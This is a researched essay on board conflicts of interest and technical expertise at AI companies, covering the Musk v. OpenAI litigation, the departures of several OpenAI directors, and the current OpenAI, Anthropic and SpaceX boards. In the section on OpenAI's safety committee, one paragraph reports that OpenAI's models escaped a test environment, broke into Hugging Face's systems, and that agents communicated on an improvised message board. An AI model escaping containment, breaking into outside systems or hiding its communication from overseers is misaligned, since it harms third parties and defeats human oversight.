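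By the trial in spring 2026, Musk's case had narrowed to two claims, unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust, according to Fortune (2026). Neither concerned the board seats. In May, the jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, CBS News reported. The verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

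Both sides then turned to a possible second phase on antitrust. Swift (2026), in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims*, thought that the trial had made those claims harder to prove because witnesses had described intense competition in AI. Gonzalez Rogers remarked that "there is a lot of competition in this particular industry." Evidence of competition would hurt a claim that Microsoft and OpenAI have a monopoly, but it would not hurt a section 8 claim in the same way, because that claim requires the two companies to be competitors.

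On July 1, 2026, Gonzalez Rogers appointed R. David Proctor, a federal judge from Alabama, to mediate the antitrust claims and any other claims without a final judgment, according to MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026). Swift and Wilts (2026) wrote in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* that the antitrust claims might now get a hearing, but noted that Gonzalez Rogers was skeptical of them.

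The mediation could cover the section 8 claim, since the complaint still lists it. But to revive it in court, Musk would have to win an appeal or persuade Gonzalez Rogers to reconsider, and the people he complained about left more than two years ago. A settlement would end the dispute without a ruling that other AI companies could rely on.

### What remains undecided for AI boards

No court has decided when an AI developer counts as a competitor of a company that funds it, supplies its computing power and sells its models. Many developers depend on large technology companies that also build AI, so the question could affect other boards.

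Hoffman and Templeton sat with the board of OpenAI, Inc., a nonprofit corporation, but its subsidiaries sold the products, so a court would also have had to decide whether the nonprofit competed with Microsoft through them. OpenAI describes its for-profit subsidiary as subject to the nonprofit board's control, which would favor Musk under Sand's approach. The subsidiaries were limited partnerships or LLCs, but in October 2025 OpenAI turned its main business into a public benefit corporation, which would make section 8 easier to apply to someone who joined that company's board today.

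The legal status of board observers may matter most for the supply of experts. A start-up might invite a senior scientist from a competing developer as an observer because she could advise its directors without becoming one. If courts accept the agencies' view, this would be risky if her employer sent her as its agent, but less risky if the start-up recruited her itself.

Cadwalader advises companies to ask director candidates about any observer positions they hold, and suggests that companies may want to bar people who are observers at competitors. A blanket ban would go further than the agencies, which said only that some observers count as directors. A company with such a ban could turn away experts whom no court has found ineligible.

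## The directors who left OpenAI over rival AI interests

Four directors, Elon Musk, Holden Karnofsky, Reid Hoffman and Shivon Zilis, left OpenAI's nonprofit board between 2018 and 2023. According to public explanations, they left over ties to other AI companies. No court or regulator ordered any of them to leave. Testimony, texts and emails from the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit add to the earlier accounts and sometimes contradict them.

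The main witnesses on these departures had reasons to slant their accounts. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was a defendant, and Zilis, a former plaintiff, has four children with Musk. The jury took only two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), so it did not have to decide whose account was true.

### Elon Musk, February 2018

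Musk co-founded OpenAI and co-chaired its board while running Tesla, which was developing AI for self-driving cars. When Musk left, OpenAI said that Tesla was becoming more focused on AI and that the departure would "eliminate a potential future conflict". It added that Musk would continue to donate and give advice.

Musk's conflict of interest existed before he left OpenAI's board. In 2017 he had hired the researcher Andrej Karpathy away from OpenAI to work at Tesla. At the trial, OpenAI's lawyers showed messages suggesting that Musk tried to recruit more of its staff before leaving the board, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). In November 2017 Musk was considering a "world-class AI lab" inside Tesla and offered Sam Altman, another founder and now OpenAI's chief executive, a seat on Tesla's board, Lopatto reported from the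 courtroom in *Musk's biggest loyalist became his biggest liability* (2026). Joshua Achiam of OpenAI testified that in February 2018 Musk told 50 to 60 staff that Tesla would soon compete with OpenAI for engineers. Musk described this as a conflict of interest, according to The American Bazaar (2026).

But the founders had also been fighting over control. In 2017 they agreed that OpenAI needed much more money for computing power and discussed setting up a for-profit company. Musk wanted full control of it, at least at first, and the others refused. Altman, Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, considered voting Musk off the board, according to WIRED's *I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me*, but Brockman and Sutskever decided this felt "wrong". Musk then left voluntarily, after writing that OpenAI was on a path of "certain failure".

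OpenAI's 2018 statement mentioned none of this. It also said Musk would keep donating, but TechCrunch's *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman* reports that he had already stopped his regular donations and was paying only for office space. According to a timeline OpenAI published later, Musk proposed in January 2018 that OpenAI merge into Tesla. He is unlikely to have proposed this if his main worry was the overlap between the two companies. His failed bid for control probably explains the timing of his exit better than the conflict of interest does.

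### Holden Karnofsky, 2021

Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds work on AI risks. He joined OpenAI's board in 2017 as part of a $30 million grant. Open Philanthropy disclosed at the time that he was engaged to Daniela Amodei, the sister of OpenAI researcher Dario Amodei. She later worked at OpenAI too. These ties to OpenAI's staff could have made it harder for him to judge their work, but they did not give him a stake in a competitor.

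The Amodeis left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with several former colleagues. Karnofsky left the board in 2021 because of the potential conflict of interest.

Holden Karnofsky had the clearest conflict of the four. His wife, Daniela Amodei, was Anthropic's president and co-founder, so he had a strong interest in its success. He could not end the tie by selling shares or leaving a job. Recusal would not have helped much either, since OpenAI and Anthropic were working on the same kind of models and nearly everything on OpenAI's agenda could matter to Anthropic.

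Karnofsky's conflict arose because OpenAI employees started a competitor, not because of anything he did. Researchers often leave AI laboratories to found new ones, so any director with close friends or family on the staff could face the same conflict.

After he left, Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board in late 2021.

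### Reid Hoffman, March 2023

Hoffman, who also sat on Microsoft's board, was a partner at the venture capital firm Greylock. In 2022 he had co-founded Inflection AI, which was building its own language models. Dastin reports in *OpenAI's long-time backer Reid Hoffman leaves board* that Greylock was funding companies that paid to use OpenAI's technology, such as Tome, which made presentation software. Hoffman announced his departure in an online post, writing that stepping down would "proactively put to rest any downstream potential issues" for OpenAI and those companies.

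The post described an apparent conflict of interest, as conflict policies define the term. Hoffman wondered whether his board seat might "look like it's leading to differential economic advancement", as quoted by NECN, and said that OpenAI had carefully avoided conflicts so far. He was presumably worried that people would think Greylock's companies got better terms or earlier access than other customers.

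Eight months later, Semafor's *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI’s board* (2023) gave a different account. People familiar with the events said Altman had asked Hoffman to leave and was "adamant" about it. Hoffman had told people his role at Inflection was small and that he had helped create the company largely for the sake of its co-founder, Mustafa Suleyman. In his public reply to Hoffman's announcement, Altman had said he looked forward to "much more collaboration".

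Semafor's sources were anonymous, Altman did not respond to its questions, and Hoffman declined to comment. But in interviews that Musk's lawyers later cited in court, Hoffman seemed unhappy about having left, which supports Semafor's account. The two explanations could both be true, since Altman may have insisted that Hoffman leave because of Inflection. But Semafor's report undermines the impression that Hoffman made the decision himself.

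Semafor argued that Hoffman should have stayed. He did not run Inflection day to day, and its failure would not have materially affected his wealth or reputation, so he had little reason to leak secrets or sabotage OpenAI. This is a fair point about motive, but a director can pass on useful knowledge without meaning to. Inflection released its chatbot, Pi, in May 2023. If Hoffman had stayed, he would have been advising Inflection on Pi while hearing OpenAI's plans for ChatGPT.

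### Shivon Zilis, March 2023

Zilis had worked in venture capital, specializing in AI, and began advising OpenAI in its early days. From 2017 she also worked for Musk on what she called his "entire AI portfolio: Tesla, Neuralink, and OpenAI", according to Lopatto. Altman later invited her to join the board. Local News Matters (2026) reported that she became a director in 2020, but the US District Court for the Northern District of California, summarizing the plaintiffs' complaint, gave the date as March 2019.

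Whichever date is correct, she already had a tie to Musk when she joined. After Musk left the board in 2018, she asked him whether to stay "close and friendly" with OpenAI to keep information flowing, and he said yes. Brockman testified that she was "proxy Elon in some ways". The other founders knew this and found it helpful, because relations with Musk were bad and she could talk to both sides.

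In July 2022, Business Insider reported that Musk was the father of Zilis's twins, born the year before. She had not told the board. Several directors wanted to remove her, but Brockman testified that he and Sutskever persuaded them to let her stay, partly because she helped manage Musk's frustrations with OpenAI. He also testified that the board held a vote.

Zilis left the board when Musk began building a competitor. In her deposition, she said that Altman had called her after hearing about Musk's plans, and that she told him it was time to resign if what he had heard was true. At trial, she no longer remembered the call. In a text to a friend, she wrote that she had to resign because Musk's "effort has become well-known".

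OpenAI's lawyers argued that Zilis knew about Musk's plans before they became public (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). The text partly supports their argument, because it gives other people's discovery of the project as her reason for leaving, but it does not show when she found out. Lopatto, who watched her testify, did not believe that Musk had kept the plans from her.

Zilis testified that she did not discuss her OpenAI work with Musk while she was a director and that her allegiance was to the best outcome for humanity. Her vote to approve Microsoft's $10 billion investment, which Musk strongly opposed, is evidence in her favor, but it doesn't show whether she passed on information, and OpenAI could not have checked. A director with close family ties to a competitor's founder is a risk even if she is completely honest. Zilis later held a senior role at xAI, the company Musk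 founded that March.

### From nine directors to six

At the start of 2023, OpenAI's board had nine members. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The other six were Hoffman, Zilis, Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, Quora's chief executive Adam D'Angelo and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman. Hoffman and Zilis left in March. Hurd had also left by July, when OpenAI began to list its directors on its website, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *These Are The People That Fired OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*. He left to run for president, so conflicts of interest account for two of the three departures.

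OpenAI had not filled any of the three seats by November. The number of outside directors had fallen by half, leaving as many insiders as outsiders. Semafor reported that Altman had been trying to add people in the preceding months. The TBPN Digest (2025) partly explains the vacancies, reporting that the board had been deadlocked for a year over which AI safety expert to appoint and that Altman and Brockman had repeatedly blocked candidates whom other directors wanted. This evidence is weak because the digest is a second-hand summary that misspells several names. If it is right, the board was short of directors mainly because its members could not agree on new ones.

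On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors (Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley) dismissed Altman. Semafor suggested that the smaller board put Altman at a disadvantage and that Hoffman might have had the stature to stop it.

The numbers support only part of this. If a decision needed a majority of all directors, four votes were enough on a board of six and would have been enough on a board of seven. Hoffman's vote alone therefore could not have saved Altman, although Hoffman might have persuaded one of the four not to vote against him. With eight or nine directors, Altman's opponents would have needed a fifth vote.

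Zilis might have cast that fifth vote to dismiss Altman, since she testified that several incidents during her time on the board had made her doubt his candor. Hurd's view is unknown. The departures made it easier for a small group to remove the chief executive, but it is impossible to know whether a full board would have kept him.

Altman returned within days. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo stayed on the board, according to Fortune (2024).

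### How much expertise the board lost

None of the four directors who left over rival interests was clearly an AI expert. Musk had led companies that employed machine learning researchers. Brockman testified that Musk "did not and does not know AI", and described Musk dismissing an early version of what became ChatGPT, saying a kid on the internet could do better. Brockman was not a neutral judge, but nobody has described Musk as a machine learning researcher. Karnofsky had spent years studying the risks of AI as a grantmaker. Hoffman's expertise was in building and financing companies.

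Zilis comes closest to being an exception. She had followed the field for over a decade and worked on AI projects at Tesla and Neuralink, so she may well have been able to spot an implausible claim. She described her job as finding and fixing bottlenecks, which is different from designing or training models.

OpenAI therefore lost experience and contacts more than technical knowledge when these directors left. One venture capitalist quoted on the Lifeboat Foundation's page thought the board had little traditional governance after Hoffman's departure.

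In November 2023, Sutskever was the only leading machine learning researcher on the board, and he was an employee who reported to Altman. The outside directors had no such researcher among them to check what management told them about the models. According to the TBPN Digest, Toner and McCauley were frustrated that they lacked the technical depth to evaluate the risks. Toner testified that Altman had not given the board "candid and complete information about the safety risks" of OpenAI's products. An outside director with AI expertise might have noticed sooner that information was missing.

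If the reported deadlock over safety experts did happen, it deprived the board of more of this kind of knowledge than all four departures did together.

### Adam D'Angelo and Poe

D'Angelo stayed on the board despite running Quora, which competed with OpenAI. In February 2023, the month before Hoffman left, Quora launched Poe to the public, a service that lets people use chatbots from several developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. D'Angelo was still promoting it at an AI conference later that year, according to *OpenAI’s board needs to say something* (2023). In early November, OpenAI announced that users would be able to build their own chatbots and offer them in a store, which was similar to what Poe already offered.

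Brockman testified that he had supported removing D'Angelo, or at least having him partially recuse himself, because Poe competed with ChatGPT. WIRED reported in 2026 that D'Angelo was still a director.

In some ways D'Angelo's conflict was stronger than Hoffman's. D'Angelo was chief executive of the competing business, and Poe was already on the market. Hoffman had co-founded Inflection but did not manage it, and Pi was still two months from release.

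But Quora was also OpenAI's customer, and Poe mostly offered access to other companies' models. OpenAI's research plans would have been much more valuable to Inflection, which was training rival models, than to Quora. D'Angelo could have stayed out of discussions about consumer products and prices and still taken part in most others, while Hoffman would have had to stay out of discussions about research as well. This may justify treating the two men differently, though it supports Brockman's idea of a partial recusal rather than doing nothing.

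The explanation in Hoffman's post, which focused on Greylock's investments in OpenAI's customers, is harder to defend. By that reasoning, a director who ran one of OpenAI's customers should have left the board too.

Altman and Brockman remained directors of OpenAI after it considered a large energy deal with Helion, a company trying to generate power from nuclear fusion, in which they had a financial interest. Zilis testified that they disclosed their interests and did not vote on the deal, and that the proposal still seemed to her "super out of left field". Disclosing his interests and not voting could also have addressed Hoffman's ties to Greylock's companies, which were OpenAI's customers. These steps would have worked less well for his ties to Inflection, a rival, because competition affects far more than one contract.

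OpenAI has since become stricter with investors. In a declaration that the US District Court for the Northern District of California quoted in a 2025 order, Altman said that certain investors would lose access to OpenAI's confidential information if they made non-passive investments in its competitors. By that standard, Hoffman had to leave the board, because a director can't do the job without confidential information. D'Angelo's position would depend on whether Quora counted as a competitor.

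### Law or choice?

Section 8 of the Clayton Act probably did not apply to any of these ties, mostly because competing sales had not yet reached the law's minimum dollar amount. The table leaves out Hoffman's seat on Microsoft's board.

| Director | Tie to another AI company | Why section 8 probably did not apply |
|---|---|---|
| Musk | Chief executive of Tesla | OpenAI had almost nothing to sell in 2018 |
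| Karnofsky | Married to a founder of Anthropic | He was not a director or officer of Anthropic |
| Hoffman | Co-founder of Inflection | Inflection had not released its chatbot |
| Zilis | Worked for Musk and had children with him | xAI was only just starting |
| D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | Poe was too new to have had significant sales in 2022 |

D'Angelo could have lost his exemption if Poe's sales had passed the floor in a later year. Quora would then have had to argue that it was OpenAI's customer, not its competitor, or that section 8 did not apply to OpenAI's nonprofit.

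The duty of loyalty applied to all five directors and gave them a legal reason to be careful, but it does not by itself remove anyone from a board.

In practice, the outcome depended on what the directors and their colleagues would accept. Karnofsky appears to have left by choice. Altman reportedly pushed Hoffman out, and a call from Altman prompted Zilis to offer her resignation. The episode is therefore limited evidence about antitrust law, but better evidence that a board can lose directors to conflicts long before any statute requires them to leave.

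### Was the conflict a pretext?

A conflict of interest is a convenient reason to remove a director. It sounds neutral and doesn't imply bad work, and outsiders can rarely check how serious the conflict was. Someone who wants a more obedient board could cite conflicts to remove critics while ignoring similar ties among allies.

There are some grounds for suspicion at OpenAI. The board did not apply a consistent standard. Zilis kept her seat in 2022 despite a closer tie to a rival-minded founder than most directors ever have, and D'Angelo kept his in 2023. Altman also tried to remove Toner for a different reason. In October 2023, she co-wrote a paper that mentioned criticism of OpenAI's safety measures, and Altman was concerned that such comments would look bad during an investigation by the Federal Trade Commission. While arguing that she should resign, he misrepresented some directors' views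 to others, according to people cited in The Star's *OpenAI's Altman ouster was result of drawn-out tensions* (2023). Brockman testified that he had also supported Toner's removal, but he did not give a reason.

But the pretext theory does not fit Hoffman's case well. Hoffman had long supported OpenAI, was more optimistic about AI than some of the other directors, and by Semafor's account was perhaps the person best placed to protect Altman in November. If Altman had been trying to pack the board with allies, he would have kept Hoffman. Hoffman was also building a competitor, which gave Altman an obvious and legitimate reason to want him gone. Pretext would be the better explanation only if there were evidence of some other quarrel between them, and none seems to have emerged at the trial.

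Zilis's conflict of interest looks even more like the real reason for her departure. Musk was starting a rival laboratory and recruiting from OpenAI, and she wrote that there was "nothing to be done". If anything, the board acted on her conflict too late.

The conflict of interest Musk cited, his role at Tesla, was real, but it was not the full explanation for his departure. His fellow founders had considered forcing him out over a dispute about control and decided against it. Musk chose to leave, so the conflict was not a pretext for removing him, but citing it spared both sides from explaining the dispute to donors and staff.

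Altman and Brockman wanted Toner off the board, and Brockman wanted D'Angelo off it or partly recused, but Toner and D'Angelo were both still directors when the board voted on Altman. Neither complaint was enough without the director's consent or the votes to remove them. Hoffman and Zilis, by contrast, agreed to leave. Complaints about conflicts may therefore work best against directors who care about appearances, who are not necessarily the ones with the most serious conflicts.

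## Conflict rules and board membership at AI companies today

OpenAI has replaced most of its board since 2023. Two of its outside directors are now machine learning researchers, but both sit only on the nonprofit's board, not the board of the company that sells ChatGPT. Executives, investors and former officials hold most of the other outside seats at OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, and several of these directors have conflicts of interest.

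### Who sits on the boards

OpenAI has two boards. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company that must balance its shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Not For Private Gain (2026), a watchdog project critical of OpenAI's restructuring, listed ten foundation directors that September:

- Bret Taylor, the chair, who runs the software company Sierra
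- Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive
- Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of Quora
- Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a physician
- Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor
- Paul Nakasone, a retired general
- Adebayo Ogunlesi, an infrastructure investor
- Nicole Seligman, a lawyer
- David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank
- Robin Vince, who runs the financial company BNY

All except Kolter also serve on the company's board. The OpenAI Foundation has since added Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment, or how to make AI systems do what people intend. He is also a board observer at the company.

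Anthropic had six directors and seven board seats on October 7, six weeks before its shares began trading, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong (loops, 2026). Common shareholders had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president. Holders of preferred shares had elected Yasmin Razavi. The other four seats belonged to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders. Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and apparently Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft, held three of those seats, and the fourth was empty.

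Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect a growing number of directors over time, as the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, the trust has the power to elect and remove a majority of the board. An entity owned by the seven co-founders would have 50.1% of the votes for the remaining seats.

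SpaceX, which absorbed Musk's xAI, relies heavily on investors who have known it for years to fill its board. Besides Musk and SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, its directors include Ira Ehrenpreis, who also sits on Tesla's board, and Randy Glein, according to Business Reporter. Glein, a venture capitalist, was a board observer for more than 16 years before he became a director in February 2026. Another director, Antonio Gracias, founded the investment firm Valor Equity Partners. KFGO reported that Valor's subsidiaries had signed three leases, worth about $20.2 billion, for AI infrastructure connected with xAI. Roelof Botha, a long-time investor at Sequoia Capital, joined the board in June, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Picks Sequoia’s Roelof Botha to Board Days After IPO* (2026).

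Anthropic and SpaceX are "controlled companies" under Nasdaq's rules because one holder or group has more than half the votes for directors. Nasdaq lets such companies operate without a majority of independent directors. SpaceX said in its *S-1/A* that it intended to use some of the exemptions for controlled companies and that Musk could elect the entire board. SpaceX still reviewed Ehrenpreis's ties to Tesla before classifying him as independent.

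### Which directors know machine learning

In the table, an outside director has a machine learning background if they have done research in the field or led technical work on training models. Running a business that sells or uses AI is not enough. Some directors with AI expertise would fail this test, because people can learn to question management's claims in other ways, but a biography usually shows whether someone passes. The table covers OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, and includes three people who come close to passing.

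| Outside director | Technical background | Disclosed ties to other AI organizations | Meets the criterion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zico Kolter, OpenAI Foundation | Machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University | Bosch and Gray Swan when he joined; C3.ai earlier | Yes |
| Paul Christiano, OpenAI Foundation | Led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 | Founded the Alignment Research Center; former trustee at Anthropic; advises a US agency that tests AI models | Yes |
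| Bret Taylor, both OpenAI boards | Software engineering | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models | No |
| Adam D'Angelo, both OpenAI boards | Software engineering | Runs Quora, whose service Poe offers several developers' chatbots | No |
| Jay Kreps, Anthropic until May 2026 | Data infrastructure | Co-founded Confluent, a data company | No |

Dario Amodei is a leading machine learning researcher, but as Anthropic's chief executive he cannot provide an outside check on management. None of the outside directors named at Anthropic or SpaceX meets the criterion.

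### What OpenAI requires of its directors

When OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary in 2019, it announced that only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold stakes in the subsidiary at one time. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the nonprofit's mission. These rules applied to stakes in OpenAI, so they did not stop directors from owning shares in a rival.

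The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed OpenAI's 2025 restructuring and obtained new conditions. Delaware's office started its review in October 2024 and hired its own lawyers and financial adviser, according to Delaware News (2025). Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, a majority of the company's directors must be independent. Independent directors may not be employees or managers, and the board must determine that they have no relationship or interest that "could compromise their judgment". Only independent directors may sit on the audit, pay and nominations committees. OpenAI also promised "robust" conflict of interest policies.

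The memorandum sets no limit on how many directors may own shares. It relies on a broader standard, which the board applies to its own members. That standard could cover a stake in a rival, a consulting contract or a research grant, none of which the 2019 limits addressed. But a lenient board could decide that a large shareholding does not compromise a director's judgment. OpenAI may have kept the old limits in its internal policy, but it has not disclosed that policy's details, according to Not For Private Gain.

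According to the watchdog, six of the ten foundation directors it listed have commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor, D'Angelo, Vélez and Vince run companies that are OpenAI customers. Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centers. Altman has invested in several of OpenAI's partners and suppliers, including the fusion company Helion.

The conflicts in this count vary widely in strength. A bank that buys AI services from OpenAI would gain little from knowing OpenAI's research plans, though the bank's chief executive might care about OpenAI's prices. None of the six ties is to a company known mainly for developing rival frontier models. Sierra and Poe come closest to competing with OpenAI, because both offer chatbots to customers OpenAI might want to serve directly.

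OpenAI now seems more willing to accept directors with ties to its customers. In 2023, Reid Hoffman cited his firm's investments in OpenAI's customers as a reason to leave the board. In July 2026, OpenAI appointed the heads of two customers, Nubank and BNY, as directors.

D'Angelo's case shows how informally boards can handle such ties. Meyer (2023), in *AI is exposing awkward ties on Meta and Microsoft boards*, quotes a post in which Altman wrote that D'Angelo had always been clear about the potential conflict, recused himself when appropriate and even offered to leave if the board thought it necessary. Greg Brockman wanted D'Angelo to leave or partly recuse himself, which is compatible with Altman's account if Altman and Brockman disagreed about which discussions the conflict affected.

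### Zico Kolter and the safety committee

Kolter chairs the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can require OpenAI to delay or stop the release of a model. He has the technical knowledge to question the company's safety claims, and he also has ties to industry.

OpenAI disclosed several of those ties when it appointed Kolter in August 2024. He was then chief expert at the engineering company Bosch and chief technical adviser to Gray Swan, a start-up that works on AI safety and security. He had also been chief data scientist at C3.ai, which sells AI software to businesses. None of these companies was a major developer of frontier models, so the ties posed less of a conflict than a job at Google or Anthropic would have.

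Gray Swan is the most relevant to Kolter's work on the committee. If the committee told OpenAI to buy more outside safety testing, a company in that business, such as Gray Swan, could benefit. Kolter could recuse himself from choosing a supplier, but it would be harder for him to stay out of every discussion about how much testing a model needs. OpenAI has not disclosed the details of its conflict policy, so outsiders cannot tell what the policy would require of him.

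The memorandum addresses a different conflict, which arises because directors who serve on both boards have duties to a nonprofit and to a company with investors. The chair of the safety committee therefore cannot be a director of the company, but may attend all meetings of its board and committees and receives the information its directors regularly get. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must also consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

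At the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, Kolter testified that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. He said its requests for more information had delayed other models, and that nobody had pushed back when it used its authority. This is some evidence that a director with industry ties can still act against a company's immediate commercial interests. Not For Private Gain found the testimony encouraging but noted that the reasons for the delays remain unknown.

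The committee's access to information may matter more than its chair's outside jobs. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. In May, staff had noticed agents communicating on an improvised message board but had not understood why it mattered. It is unclear whether anyone told the committee about the earlier problems. Not For Private Gain also found no public evidence that the committee, whose members work part-time, has dedicated staff.

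Christiano's appointment gives the committee a second machine learning researcher. It may also help OpenAI meet another condition of the memorandum, which required one more director to serve only on the nonprofit's board within a year of the restructuring. OpenAI had not named anyone by September. The memorandum refers to a "current" director, which could mean someone already on the board in 2025, so Christiano might not count under a strict reading.

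### The trust that elects Anthropic's directors

Anthropic's clearest conflict rule applies to the trustees who choose a majority of its directors, not to the directors. When former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke joined the trust in July 2026, Anthropic explained that trustees hold no equity in the company, do not share in its profits and are paid only for their time and service. The existing trustees select new ones in consultation with the company.

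Anthropic's trustees cannot hold a financial stake in the company, so they have no direct financial reason to put profit ahead of safety. But this rule also excludes many people who know Anthropic's technology well. A former Anthropic researcher would have to give up all their shares to become a trustee, while academics and officials without Anthropic shares don't face this obstacle. The rule covers stakes in Anthropic, so a trustee's shares in a competitor would raise a separate conflict.

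The trust began with five members, whom Anthropic described as experts in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Two of them soon left because of their other work. Jason Matheny, the head of the research organization RAND, stepped down in December 2023 to avoid potential conflicts with its policy work. Christiano left in April 2024 to become head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models.

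Both men had a public role that could require them to judge the company they were helping to oversee. RAND advises governments on AI policy, which could affect Anthropic's business, and Christiano's new employer would be evaluating models like Anthropic's. Neither departure involved a stake in a rival developer. Experts in AI safety are more likely to face conflicts between public roles and board seats, because governments also want their advice.

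Christiano has handled a similar conflict at OpenAI differently. He serves on the OpenAI Foundation's board while remaining a senior technical adviser at the institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The foundation says that in his government role he will recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations, including those of competitors' models. Recusal from competitors' evaluations makes sense because a harsh one could benefit OpenAI. The arrangement gives OpenAI an expert director, but it deprives the government of his help with evaluations, one of his main areas of work there.

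OpenAI did not say in its announcement whether Christiano still owns OpenAI shares from his years as an employee. If he does, he has a financial interest in releases that his committee can delay. Anthropic's rule would not allow a trustee to keep such a stake in Anthropic.

Even Anthropic's rule covers only a trustee's current finances. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, joined the trust in January 2026 and left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. A trustee who hopes to work for the company may be reluctant to oppose its managers. There is no evidence that the prospect of a job affected Cuéllar's decisions, but a waiting period between the two positions would make such influence easier to rule out.

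The newest trustee, the Harvard astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs, had a tie to Anthropic through Harvard, a customer. The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026) reports that, as an adviser to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, he had helped secure access to AI models, including Anthropic's Claude. The faculty announced his departure from that role less than three weeks before Anthropic announced his appointment. He remains on the faculty's generative AI committee, so the tie may not have ended completely.

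Stubbs joined Bernanke, the global health executive Neil Buddy Shah and the national security expert Richard Fontaine on Anthropic's trust (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Cuéllar's place was still vacant. Stubbs uses AI in his research, but none of the four is known as a machine learning researcher. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that the trust looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

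Anthropic also lost a director with a technical background in May, when Jay Kreps resigned. Anthropic had valued his expertise in data infrastructure and open-source software. Loops only presumes that he left because of a conflict of interest, so his departure is weak evidence that conflicts deprive boards of technical knowledge.

### Investors whose funds back competitors

Some large technology companies have accepted directors whose investment firms fund their competitors. At the end of 2023, Meyer identified three of them:

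- **Marc Andreessen at Meta.** Besides OpenAI, his venture firm had invested in Mistral AI and Character AI, which also competed with Meta's AI work.
- **Reid Hoffman at Microsoft.** Inflection's chatbot competed with Microsoft's Copilot assistants, and Tome, where he was also a director, competed with PowerPoint.
- **John Doerr at Alphabet, Google's parent company.** He chaired the venture firm Kleiner Perkins, an investor in Together AI, which competed with Google's cloud business. Doerr had stopped working on new investments more than seven years earlier.

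Meta nominated Andreessen to its board again in 2026. Meyer's descriptions of Hoffman and Doerr are from December 2023, and either man may have left his board since. Hoffman's conflict over Inflection shrank in March 2024, when Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff, including co-founder Mustafa Suleyman.

Section 8 applies to both private and publicly traded corporations, although Meyer reported that these arrangements were legal because it covers only publicly traded ones. A better explanation in Andreessen's case is that his tie to the competitors was an investment, not a position as director or officer. In Hoffman's case, Tome may have had too few sales for the law to apply.

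Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and the three directors did not respond to Meyer's request for comment. The companies had publicly explained some business dealings, but not these competitive ties. In its 2023 proxy statement, Meta disclosed that Andreessen had interests in Coinbase, which bought advertising from Meta, and in Within, which Meta acquired. The company said neither relationship interfered with his independent judgment, but did not say whether he had recused himself from the decision to buy Within. David Berger, a Silicon Valley lawyer, told Meyer that proxy statements follow the disclosure rules, which do not require companies to describe competitive conflicts.

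Nell Minow, a corporate governance specialist, told Meyer that each of the three should choose one company and give up the other seat. She doubted recusal would work, because AI affects "every aspect of operations and strategy". Charles Elson, the founding director of a corporate governance center at the University of Delaware, thought even Doerr had a conflict, because Kleiner Perkins still paid him and he still owed the firm a duty.

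Berger replied that companies often invite such directors for their deep knowledge of the sector, and that Silicon Valley has benefited from knowledge moving between companies. He thought boards had to weigh the risk against the value of that knowledge and decide whether they trusted the person not to misuse information. He acknowledged that close links between companies could encourage monopolies and leave very rich people out of touch.

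Minow's objection to recusal seems stronger today than in 2023, at least for Meta, because developing frontier models is now central to its strategy. Berger's defense depends on what the investor knows. A venture capitalist who sees many start-ups can tell a board where the market is going, but may be no better than other executives at judging a plan for training a model. Meta might therefore be accepting a conflict without gaining a director with AI expertise.

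Shareholders are unlikely to settle the dispute, because they rarely vote a director out. Douglas Chia, a governance scholar at Rutgers Law School, saw more risk of lawsuits when a company buys a smaller rival in which one of its directors has a stake.

### Why boards choose these people

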